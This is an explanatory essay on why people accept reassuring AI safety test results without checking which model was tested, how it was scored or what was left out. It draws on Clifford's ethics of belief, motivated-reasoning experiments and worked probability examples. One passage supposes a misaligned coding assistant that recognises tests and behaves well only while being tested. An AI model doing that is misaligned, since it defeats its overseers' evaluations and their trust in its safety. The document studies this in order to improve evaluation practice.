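# Motivated acceptance of favourable AI safety evidence without checking its provenance

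## What it means to accept safety evidence without checking its origin

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. Regulators, customers and the companies' own managers use those results to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Many of them want the answer to be yes. Motivated acceptance occurs when that wish leads someone to accept a reassuring result without finding out which model the testers used, how they scored it or what they left out.

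### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the best-known philosophical treatment of this habit in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner has heard doubts about whether it is seaworthy and thinks that perhaps he should have it overhauled, at great expense. He talks himself out of this by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

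Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because he got his belief "by stifling his doubts" when he could have investigated. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He says this lessens the owner's guilt "not one jot", because the fault lies in how the owner came by his belief, and the safe voyages do not improve the evidence he had when the ship sailed. This second ending is more useful for thinking about test results, because a manager who accepts an unchecked result may well turn out to be right about the model and still have had no good grounds for saying so.

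A standard objection to Clifford is that the owner was wrong to send the ship out without an inspection, which he could have ordered however certain he was, and not wrong to believe it was sound. Clifford raises this objection himself and partly accepts it. He agrees that people who cannot help believing something can still choose what to do about it, so certainty never removes the duty to investigate. But he denies that we can condemn the act without condemning the belief, because someone who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly and completely as someone really in doubt. On this view, an owner who badly wanted the ship to be sound might hire an inspector and then interpret the report too favourably. Clifford gives no evidence for this psychological claim, though experimenters have since tested similar ones.

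Philosophers disagree about how far the duty reaches. Clifford wrote that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) adds a second principle, in Peter van Inwagen's wording, against ignoring relevant evidence or dismissing it in a facile way. This principle covers what evidence people look for as well as what they conclude from the evidence they already have. William James replied to Clifford in 1896 that we may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, but only when a choice is momentous, we cannot avoid making it, and evidence cannot settle it. Records can settle whether a test used the model that a company is about to release, so James's exception does not apply to that question. *The Ethics of Belief* explains that a moderate follower of Clifford can relax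 his standard for the belief that there is milk in the fridge but keep it for a health official judging a drug trial, a case that seems much closer to the release of a powerful AI model.

The shipowner is an imperfect example because he works himself into his conviction "knowingly and willingly" and profits from the wreck. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using such a case to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. Nottelmann and Fessenbecker (2020), in *Honesty and inquiry*, argued that the shipowner is in important ways untypical of the believers Clifford thought blameworthy, and that Clifford's famous motto is mostly a rhetorical flourish. People who accept a good test result too easily are probably less calculating than the shipowner, generally, and many of them never had a doubt to suppress.

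### Evaluations and the terms for judging them

An *evaluation* of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model inputs, observes what it does, and draws a conclusion about the model. In a simple safety evaluation, a tester might send the model several hundred requests for help with dangerous acts and count how many it refuses. Developers often publish such results in a *system card*, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. The results can also go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An *outside reviewer* is someone independent of the developer who examines the developer's tests or claims about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this work third-party assessment.

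*Favourable evidence* is a result that supports the conclusion the person judging it wants to reach. A high refusal rate, for example, is favourable evidence for a developer who is eager to release a model, but not for a critic who hopes to show that the model is dangerous.

The *provenance* of a piece of evidence is its documented origin and history. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a document from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which can be used to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For a test result, that means a record of what was tested and with what settings, how the results were scored and selected, and who passed them on.

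*Authenticity* is narrower and means that the evidence is what its presenter says it is. Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), in the United States Code, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. A 1977 committee comment on Minnesota's rule, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, puts this step before any weighing of the item. But authenticity establishes little on its own. The advisory notes to the federal rules point out that a newspaper can be genuine and still leave open who had the authority or responsibility for what it printed.

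*Validity* is whether authentic evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework from Salaudeen and colleagues to check whether an evaluation measures the property it is meant to (construct validity), covers the relevant aspects of that property (content validity), and produces findings that carry over to other settings (external validity). A repeatable score does not establish any of these. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains, a benchmark (a standard test that many developers use) can give the same score every time while systematically missing part of its target.

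A toy safety case shows how an authentic result can lack validity. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that thinks it 50% likely that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once in use. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, independently on each task, its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, and the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, it is certain to pass, just as a harmless assistant is, and the odds stay even. The 1,000 clean results are genuine in both cases, but the company can't tell from them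 which case it is in.

### One result, traced back to its source

Suppose a slide in a release meeting reads, "The model refused 98% of dangerous requests." The figure comes from 490 refusals out of 500 requests.

Readers infer much of what the slide means. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes how people commonly read HELM Safety's single score, an average across five benchmarks, as a measure of how safe a model is. A score supports such a claim only if there is a warrant, a reason to think that the score tracks the property in question. The test's intended use therefore matters. If the testers designed it to compare chatbots, a score of 98% gives little support for approving a model that will operate laboratory equipment.

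Somebody also summarised the 500 answers as one percentage, which can hide where the model failed. If all ten requests that the model answered were about nerve agents, and the test contained only twelve on that subject, the model refused every request on other subjects but helped with ten of the twelve on nerve agents.

Somebody also chose which run to report. The team may have run the test six times, with slightly different standing instructions to the model each time, and put the best result on the slide when the other five came out near 90%.

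The scorer, a person or a program, decided which answers counted as refusals. A program that looks for an apology in the first sentence will count an answer as a refusal even if the model then gives the instructions.

A person or program had to send the requests to the model and collect its answers before anyone could score them. If that program cut off every answer after forty words, the scorer never saw the rest.

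The origin of the test items also matters. If the developer had used the same 500 requests to train the model to refuse, the 98% result would show that the training worked on those wordings, but not how the model responds to new ones. Even new items measure safety only indirectly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy of a proxy", in which test designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks in that review explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard.

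The result also depends on the settings and safeguards used in the test. A separate filter may have blocked most of the requests before they reached the model. If so, the 98% describes the model and filter together, and anyone who later runs the model without the filter is using a different system from the one tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers describe the relevant safeguards that were active during the test.

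The tested model may also differ from the released one. Training produces a series of saved versions, or *checkpoints*, and the testers may have used one from weeks before the release. If the developer then trained the model further to make it more helpful, the 98% describes a version that no customer will use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also requires the developer to specify which tested versions were identical to the released one, or to make clear that none was. If none was, the developer should estimate how far the tested and released versions differ in capability.

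A wrong checkpoint is a failure of authenticity, since everyone in the meeting takes "the model" to mean the one up for release. Reused training requests are a failure of validity, because the number is genuine but does not support the conclusion. The best of six runs is harder to classify. It is a real result, and whether it was misrepresented depends on what the slide led people to assume. Real AI safety results have failed at several of these points, and even a careful safety case is open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

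### When an acceptance is motivated

A reader who checks none of this might be indulging a wish, but there are other explanations, and they call for different remedies.

In fraud, the person who supplies the evidence knows that the result came from a different model and says otherwise. The reader who believes it may be entirely sincere. Clifford thought that fraud and careless belief were connected, because people who believe whatever is comfortable make their neighbours readier to deceive them. In honest error, the reader does check where the result came from, but misreads a log or opens the wrong file.

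Lack of time is probably the most common excuse for not checking evidence. Clifford rejects it, saying of the man too busy to study a question, "Then he should have no time to believe." He may be right that the busy reader isn't entitled to the conclusion, but a lack of time to check doesn't show that the reader wanted the conclusion to be true. Someone who has forty results to get through by Friday and checks none of them is equally careless with the welcome and the unwelcome ones.

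It can be reasonable to trust evidence without checking it personally. In a part of the essay reprinted on the Internet Infidels website, Clifford says that before taking people's word, we need reason to think that they are honest, that they were in a position to know, and that they used good judgment. He is content to believe a chemist about how to make a substance without repeating the experiment, because other chemists question and verify such results. A reader can likewise rely on a testing organisation whose methods competent outsiders inspect. Clifford also observes that most people, once satisfied that a witness is honest, forget to ask whether the witness might be mistaken. For example, an honest writer of a system card can be wrong about which checkpoint the test team loaded.

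To call an acceptance motivated, one has to show that the same person would have checked the same evidence if it had been unwelcome. Suppose a manager accepted the 98% without question, but the slide had instead given 60%, with the same source, the same amount of detail and the same time before the meeting. If the manager would then have asked which checkpoint the score came from, whether the scorer was broken, or whether somebody could run the test again, the wish for a good result explains why they didn't ask about the 98%. If they would have accepted the 60% just as readily, some other explanation fits better.

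Motivated acceptance has to be shown by indirect evidence, because the meeting where someone would have questioned the good result never took place. A financial stake in the release shows only that the manager had a reason to want good results. A year's record of queries is better evidence if it contains many requests to rerun tests after bad results and hardly any after good ones. A pair of results from the same test and the same month is even better if the manager sent back the bad one and accepted the good one.

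Even a pair of results like that can mislead, because people also check what surprises them. If five earlier versions of the model all scored around 97%, a score of 60% is a sensible reason to suspect a bug and a score of 98% is not, whatever result people hoped for. A fair comparison uses results that are about equally surprising. A jump from 60% to 98% should raise the same questions as a fall from 98% to 60%. If people investigate the fall but present the jump without checking it, the case for motivated acceptance is fairly strong.

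## How wanting a conclusion changes how hard people check

To study how wanting a conclusion affects checking, psychologists give people the same evidence but arrange for it to be welcome to some and unwelcome to others. They record how long people look at it, what they check and what they end up believing. These experiments approximate a test that nobody can run on a real release meeting, which would be to repeat it with a worse safety result and see whether the manager asks more questions.

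### From the wish to the unasked question

In her influential paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that people can have when they reason. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer. In her view, both goals influence which memories, rules and methods people use. People who want to be accurate use the ones that seem most appropriate, and people who want a certain conclusion use the ones that seem most likely to lead to it.

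Kunda argues that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they find enough to support it. But their search for support is biased. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and work out a theory about why their personality suits them to study. The memories are real and the theory may be sensible, so they feel that they have reasoned fairly. They don't notice that they used only part of what they know, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from other psychologists.

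Wanting a conclusion to be true can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan explain this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using a contrast Gilovich had drawn a decade earlier. People who like a claim in effect ask, "Can I believe this?" They can usually answer yes quickly, because almost any claim has some supporting evidence. People who dislike a claim ask, "Must I believe this?" They search for longer and are more likely to find a fault, because almost every body of evidence has some weakness in its method, analysis or sample.

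Suppose the manager asks whether a refusal rate of 98% fits with the model being safe. It does, so the manager stops checking, and no doubt about the checkpoint ever comes up. If the slide shows 60% instead, the manager asks whether the figure could be wrong, and there are many ways it could be. Either response feels sensible at the time, and the manager, who sees only one slide, can't compare the two and notice the difference.

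Dawson and colleagues point out that strict and lenient standards can both be reasonable. American courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials but only a balance of probability in civil ones. The problem arises when people choose a standard based on the conclusion they want. In related work they describe, people endorsed a version of "Must I?" as the right standard for judging claims they wanted to reject, and a version of "Can I?" for claims they wanted to accept.

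Kunda notes that people still often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong, and Dawson and colleagues add that the answer to "Must I believe this?" is sometimes a clear yes. A developer whose model fails a test badly and repeatedly will therefore probably come to accept the failure. Good results are a bigger worry because nobody may ever look for flaws in them.

### The strip that never changed colour

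The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the best-known experiment on this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints Dan Gilbert's summary of it. Ditto and Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

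The people who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. Ditto and Lopez also found that people who got bad news were more likely to repeat the test. A developer who asks for a rerun after a poor score but not after a good one is doing something very similar.

In another task, the two researchers asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time until they felt sure. The cards made him look unintelligent. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept going, apparently looking for something to his credit. What people wanted to believe directly affected how much evidence they collected. Those who disliked him had no reason to feel they had been unfair, since every card they had read pointed the same way.

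Neither result proves that the wish was the cause. Most people who feel well expect a medical test to confirm it, so a test result that contradicts this is surprising as well as unpleasant. A person with no preference either way might also wait longer, or test again, before believing that someone who felt well had a dangerous deficiency. Surprise could also explain the finding about the student, if people tend to expect someone they like to be clever.

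### Looking for the card that could break the rule

Time spent on a result is only a rough measure of checking, because people can look at a result for minutes without thinking about what might be wrong with it. Dawson and colleagues used a puzzle called the Wason selection task to test whether people look for evidence that could disprove a claim. A person sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other.

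The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter on its back. Typically, only around 20% of people get this right. The rest tend to choose the 4, which can only agree with the rule, and leave out the 7, which could refute it.

In their first study, Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. The questions led nearly everyone to score clearly high or clearly low. The students then heard that scientists studying monks and rabbis wanted to check whether everyone of one emotional type had died early. They saw four cards, each representing one of the men, marked "low emotionality", "high emotionality", "early death" and "late death". They had to choose the two cards that would test the hypothesis.

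Some students tested the hypothesis that people of their own emotional type die young, which implied that they might too. Of these students, 46% (11 of 24) chose the right two cards, compared with 10% (2 of 20) of those who tested the same kind of hypothesis about the other type. Most students in both groups turned over the card for the emotional type in the hypothesis. The gap arose because more students in the first group also turned over the card marked late death, which could reveal a man of that type who had lived a long time.

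In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All Asian Americans are smart" or "All women are bad drivers", and could turn over as many cards as they liked. Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% for a negative stereotype about someone else's group, 14% for a positive one about their own and 20% for a positive one about another. The two groups testing positive stereotypes were small, and only two people in each chose correctly.

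Students testing a flattering rule did about as badly as students with no stake in the rule. Wanting to reject a rule made students much better at testing it, but there is no clear sign that wanting to accept one made them worse. They may not have had much room to get worse, since only about one in six of the unthreatened students succeeded. Still, students with no stake in the rule tested it poorly. If safety evaluations are similar, a good result would not be examined properly just because a manager stopped wanting it.

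Dawson and colleagues addressed one rival explanation, that people reason better about stereotypes of their own group because they know more about them. If so, members of a group should also have done better on its positive stereotypes, but they did not. Another explanation, that people simply disbelieved the negative stereotypes, is harder to rule out. A woman who knows several good women drivers already has grounds to think the rule about women drivers is false, and earlier experimenters had found that people do better on the card task when they suspect the rule is false. This objection applies less to the first study, because students were randomly assigned a hypothesis to test and few can have had firm views about emotionality and lifespan among monks. Even so, a healthy student might reasonably doubt that people like them all die early.

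### Wish or expectation

Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s explained every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without appealing to motive. They argued that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Some theorists concluded that experiments could never settle the question.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised the two standard designs for studying motivated reasoning in politics. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change its result, so that the result suits some readers' politics and not others'. In the other, they keep the information the same but change which party endorses it. The researchers intend to change only what readers want to believe, but both designs also change other things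 that bear on a sensible judgement.

A careful reader with no preferred conclusion would still look harder at the methods of a study that contradicts twenty earlier ones, just as they would look harder at a sudden fall in a model's score. Such a reader would also treat a party's endorsement as some evidence that a policy is good, if the party has usually backed policies that the reader, on reflection, thought were good. A reader who examines only the unexpected result would look just like someone who cannot bear to be wrong.

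An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the answer to a factual question is above 50. They then receive a message saying that it is above 50. A coin toss decided whether the message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Given the person's prior belief, the truthful source had a 90% chance of sending this message and the lying source had a 10% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the person should now be 90% confident that the message is true. If the message had said "below 50", they should be only 10% confident. Their prior belief alone produces this difference of 80 percentage points in how much they trust the source, without any wish for a particular answer.

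The objection does not fully rule out motivated reasoning, because the expectation may itself come from an earlier wish. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that people who are confident because they want something to be true respond to new information much like people who have good evidence for it. A manager who persuaded herself last year that the company's models are safe may be consistent in doubting every bad result this year. To show that a wish is affecting her judgment now, an experimenter has to cancel out the effect of the expectation.

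### A message from True News or Fake News

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the subject of provenance, because it asked people to judge where a message came from. The economist Michael Thaler asked people in the United States questions with numerical answers, many of them on politically sensitive subjects. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each person gave the median of their beliefs, which is the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

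They then saw a message saying that the answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was to have come from True News. Each person had just called "above" and "below" equally likely, so the calculation in the last example gives 50% for either message. Their expectations gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other, however strong their politics.

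Thaler sets this out in a simple model. A person's confidence that the source is truthful, measured as a log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that it is truthful divided by the probability that it is not), is a sum of three terms:

log-odds after the message = log-odds before it + log(*L*) + *φ* × *m*

Here *L* is how many times more likely the true source is to send that message than the fake one, *m* is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and *φ* is how strongly the person's wishes affect their judgement. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, *φ* is zero. Because the message is about the person's own median, *L* equals 1 and its logarithm is zero. If people still trust one message more than the other, the last term is the natural explanation.

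Thaler ran the main experiment in June 2018 with workers on Amazon's online labour marketplace, and analysed the answers of 987 who passed basic checks of attention and understanding. He paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. On the political questions, people thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News than one that did not. The average answer was 57%, so the two figures were roughly 62% and 53%. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Thaler confirmed it a year later in a second experiment with new participants.

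People also trusted Fake News more than True News on these topics, by about 6 points. Fake News always said the answer was lower still when someone's guess was too low, and higher still when it was too high. Thaler argues that people's errors partly reflect what they wanted to believe, so a false message that made the error worse was often welcome. People showed no such preference on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

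Thaler discusses one remaining alternative explanation. If people's first guesses were less favourable to their party than their real beliefs, they would have an honest reason to trust the favourable message. This could happen if, for instance, they thought harder once the second page appeared and arrived at a more partisan view. He found no sign that they thought for longer about one kind of message than the other. They spent an average of 14.6 seconds on pages with welcome messages and 14.8 seconds on pages with unwelcome ones.

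People spent no longer on unwelcome messages than on welcome ones, and there was nothing on the page to investigate, but they still judged the source differently. If wishes affected people only by making them stop checking sooner, they should have spent longer on the unwelcome messages, as they did with the test strip. A wish can therefore change what people believe about where evidence came from even when they give it equal attention. A difference of 9 points probably wouldn't lead anyone to accept a result with an obviously false label, but it could matter more when the label is missing and people have to guess the source.

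### Which wishes matter

Wanting something to be true is not always enough to produce the effect. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same method on questions where one answer is nicer to believe, such as how many children with leukaemia survive for at least five years. Across two experiments with more than 1,500 people, participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the experiment that also covered politics and people's own performance, participants rated news that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true than news that didn't, and news that they had done better than they expected 8.5 points more likely to be true than news that they had done worse.

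If this carries over to AI, a member of the public who would merely be happier if models were safe should judge a reassuring result fairly. An engineer who spent a year on the safeguards may not, because the result also reflects on their own work. Thaler also cites an experiment by Kai Barron in which money alone did not seem to produce the bias, so a financial interest in a release may affect people's private beliefs less than outsiders tend to assume.

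Having to argue for a conclusion seems to have a considerable effect on how people read evidence. Little and Nunnari tested this by varying the order in which people receive information. Someone who reasons well should reach the same view from the same facts in any order. But the order will matter if people first learn which conclusion they are supposed to favour and this affects how they read the rest.

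In their first study, Little and Nunnari told people which party's politicians had endorsed a real ballot proposition, either before or after showing them reasons for or against it. Endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of a favourable reason, and people found reasons more persuasive when they agreed with the endorsement. Older research had treated such patterns as signs of motivated reasoning, but people who sincerely trust their party would show them too. Whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reasons made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect.

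In their second study, Little and Nunnari told people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many people believe, and arises mainly when people are arguing.

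This is hard to reconcile with Thaler's results on politics. Little and Nunnari call his design particularly sharp but note that everyday news rarely comes as a message about one's own guess. They also chose propositions with supporters in both parties, which may have prompted less partisanship than questions on crime or race. On either reading, the person who drafts a safety case seems vulnerable to this bias, because they usually know before reading any of the evidence that the document will argue that the system is safe.

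Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* (2025) more closely resembles the relationship between a developer and its readers. Participants played disclosure games, in which a sender who knows a fact chooses what to reveal about it and a receiver has to work out the truth. Receivers should be suspicious of gaps. If a developer ran three tests and mentions one, for example, a reader should suspect that the other two went worse. Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the fact concerned the receivers themselves and whether suspicion would lead them to a belief they liked. Compared with neutral games, receivers were less sceptical when scepticism threatened their self-image, and no more sceptical when it flattered them.

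In these games, wanting a conclusion lowered people's standard for welcome messages but did not raise it for unwelcome ones, roughly the reverse of the card puzzles. Thaler found shifts in both directions. Compared with messages on neutral topics, people trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more and messages that did not about 5 points less. These tasks differ too much for a simple average. So when a manager asks for more reruns after bad results than after good ones, the good results may have received too little scrutiny, the bad ones too much, or both.

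None of these researchers studied people who evaluate AI models. Dawson and colleagues tested undergraduates, and Thaler's main experiment used online workers. Professional testers know far more about how a test can go wrong, which might protect them from the bias. But they often judge their own or their colleagues' work, and Thaler's evidence suggests that this kind of stake produces bias. Researchers could check by sending professional testers evaluation reports that differ only in their scores, choosing scores that are equally surprising, and counting the questions the testers ask.

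### Getting people to question a welcome result

Paying people to be right does little to make them more accurate. Dawson and colleagues report that rewards and fines in the card task made participants highly motivated, but most still got it wrong. Thaler paid participants for honest probabilities, and they still preferred welcome messages in every round. Kunda lists several experiments in which incentives or appeals to be accurate failed to remove a bias, including a 1984 one by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. She explains that trying harder helps only if people know a better way to reason, recognise that it is better and can remember it when they need it.

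Lord, Lepper and Preston told some of their participants to consider the opposite, by asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the other result. This corrected people's judgements better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The manager with the 98% slide could list the questions that a score of 60% would have raised, then ask them about the 98%. The method takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to admit to wanting a particular result.

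A variation on the card puzzle gives some idea of how much such a prompt can help. Dawson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klaus Fiedler and Guido Hertel asked people to test a claim that a drug made its users immune to AIDS, told them to try to refute it, and hinted that the manufacturer was disreputable. About 35% chose the right cards, compared with the usual 20% or so. That is still below the 46% and 52% who chose correctly when they had a personal reason to want a rule to be false, although comparisons between separate experiments are loose. Dawson and colleagues also don't expect people who solve one puzzle because they dislike its rule to do better at the next.

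People can also read the evidence before they know which side they will argue. In the study by Little and Nunnari, this reduced the effect of having to argue a side from nearly 12% to about 7%. A company could have someone assess the raw results before deciding who will write the case for release, much as scientists sometimes analyse data without knowing which way the result points.

Accountability, in this research, means expecting to have to justify a judgement to other people. Kunda reviews experiments in which it made people more careful. They gave less weight to whatever they had read first, used ethnic stereotypes less when grading essays, and were less overconfident when predicting someone's answers to a personality test. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock stressed that accountability helps most when people don't know their audience's views, since otherwise they can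 lean towards what it wants to hear. A safety team that reports to an executive known to favour release therefore lacks the kind of accountability that helps most.

Accountability has drawbacks. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person gave more attention to useless details because they were trying to take everything into account. Participants in most of these studies also had no preferred conclusion, so accountability is less certain to help a manager who badly wants to release a model.

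Timing also seems critical. In Tetlock's experiments, people reasoned more carefully only if they learned, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify themselves. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgement, made no difference. A manager who hears about an outside review a week after accepting the 98% may prepare a better defence of the figure without looking any harder at where it came from.

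## What one-sided checking does to the strength of evidence

When a manager questions only the bad results, faulty good ones go undetected. An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens a good result as evidence.

A company tests its models and records each result in a report as a pass or a fail. A sound test passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. But 30% of reports are broken, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong checkpoint, and a broken report shows a pass or a fail at random, regardless of whether the model is safe. Before anyone reads a report, the model has a 50% chance of being safe. Anyone who checks a broken report finds the fault, and the rerun is sound.

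### Three ways of checking the same reports

Suppose the company tests 1,000 safe models and 1,000 unsafe ones. If it checks every report and reruns the broken tests, 900 safe models and 200 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 900 in 1,100 chance, or 81.8%, of being safe.

Now suppose nobody checks anything. Of the 1,000 unsafe models, 700 get a sound report and 140 of those pass. The other 300 get a broken report and 150 of those pass, for a total of 290. Among the safe models, 630 pass on sound reports and 150 on broken ones, for a total of 780. A model that passes now has a 72.9% chance of being safe (780 in 1,070).

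Finally, suppose the company checks only the failures. The 290 unsafe models that passed keep their passes. Another 150 unsafe models failed on broken reports, and 30 of them pass when the company reruns their tests, bringing the number of unsafe models with passes to 320. The company also reruns the tests of 150 safe models that failed on broken reports, and 135 of them pass, bringing the number of safe models with passes to 915. A model that passes therefore has a 74.1% chance of being safe (915 in 1,235).

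| Reports checked | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 90% | 81.8% | 11.1% |
| None | 29% | 78% | 72.9% | 23.7% |
| Failures only | 32% | 91.5% | 74.1% | 11.1% |

A pass is thus slightly better evidence of safety under one-sided checking than under no checking, because the reruns turn fails into passes for many more safe models than unsafe ones. But false assurance, meaning a final pass for an unsafe model, also becomes more common. Under one-sided checking, 32% of unsafe models pass, compared with 29% when nobody checks and 20% when the company checks everything. The company benefits because it wrongly fails 8.5% of its safe models instead of 22%, but the public faces more unsafe models that have passed.

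One-sided checking does the most damage when readers don't know about it. The company can truthfully say that it investigates suspicious results and reruns faulty tests. A reader who assumes it does this for every report will put the chance that a passing model is safe at 81.8%, when it is 74.1%.

### Running the test until it passes

A company can also rerun a test after a valid failure. Suppose every report is sound, but the company gives each model up to three tries and stops at the first pass. If the tries are independent, an unsafe model fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so it passes 48.8% of the time. A safe model passes 99.9% of the time. A model that passes then has a 67.2% chance of being safe, which is lower than if three reports in ten were broken and the company checked none of them.

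A full record of the tries would let a reader judge a model's safety much more accurately. A model that passes on the first try has an 81.8% chance of being safe. One that fails once and then passes has a 36% chance, and one that passes only on the third try has a 6.6% chance. If a slide shows only the final pass, the reader can't tell these three models apart, even though every result is authentic.

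Combining the two habits weakens the evidence further. If three reports in ten are broken and the company checks only failures and allows three tries, 68.6% of unsafe models pass. A model that passes then has a 59.3% chance of being safe, not much higher than the 50% it started with. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. A model that fails for the same reason every time will gain little from reruns, though it has a better chance if its instructions change between runs.

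### Kelly's case for looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argued that people can reasonably examine evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them. He starts from a well-known finding that when supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder, both sides tend to become more confident.

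One possible explanation is dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading, and so dismisses it without examining it. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable because it makes people's conclusions depend on the order in which they encounter the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, a dogmatist would side with whichever one they consulted first, even if they went to that expert first only because the office was nearer.

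But the people in these experiments read the unwelcome studies more carefully and often found real flaws. Kelly distinguishes this from dogmatism using Cebes, a character in Plato, who in Kelly's version doubts that humans have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. Cebes would be a dogmatist if he rejected the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him listen closely and he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses, he has a good reason to reject the argument, one that would be just as good for someone who believed in immortal souls.

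Kelly says the same about wishes. Robert Nozick openly looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to believe in it, and any real flaw he found would count fully against those arguments. If a manager checks a scorer only because they hated the score, and finds that it is broken, the company should still rerun the test.

Kelly treats how long to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question about what else one could do with the time. Someone with a flight to catch may reasonably stop thinking about an argument. Scientists spend more effort on results that don't fit their theories than on those that do, and Kelly does not find this unreasonable. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) attributes to him the view that selective scrutiny is practically rational. Kelly himself is more cautious about ordinary people, saying only that one might hesitate to condemn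 in them what seems reasonable in science.

The invented example supports him if the company has good grounds for confidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models are safe. With no checking, 269 models fail and 731 pass. Broken reports account for 150 of the failures (56%) and 150 of the passes (21%). Someone with time to check one report is therefore more than twice as likely to find a broken one by checking a failure as by checking a pass.

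This advantage depends on the starting probability that the model is safe. If it is 50%, broken reports account for 32% of failures and 28% of passes, so there is little reason to check one more than the other. If only one model in ten is safe, the figures are 23% and 44%, and there is more reason to check the passes. A manager who is 90% confident that a model is safe mainly because they want to release it can't use the 56% figure to defend checking only failures.

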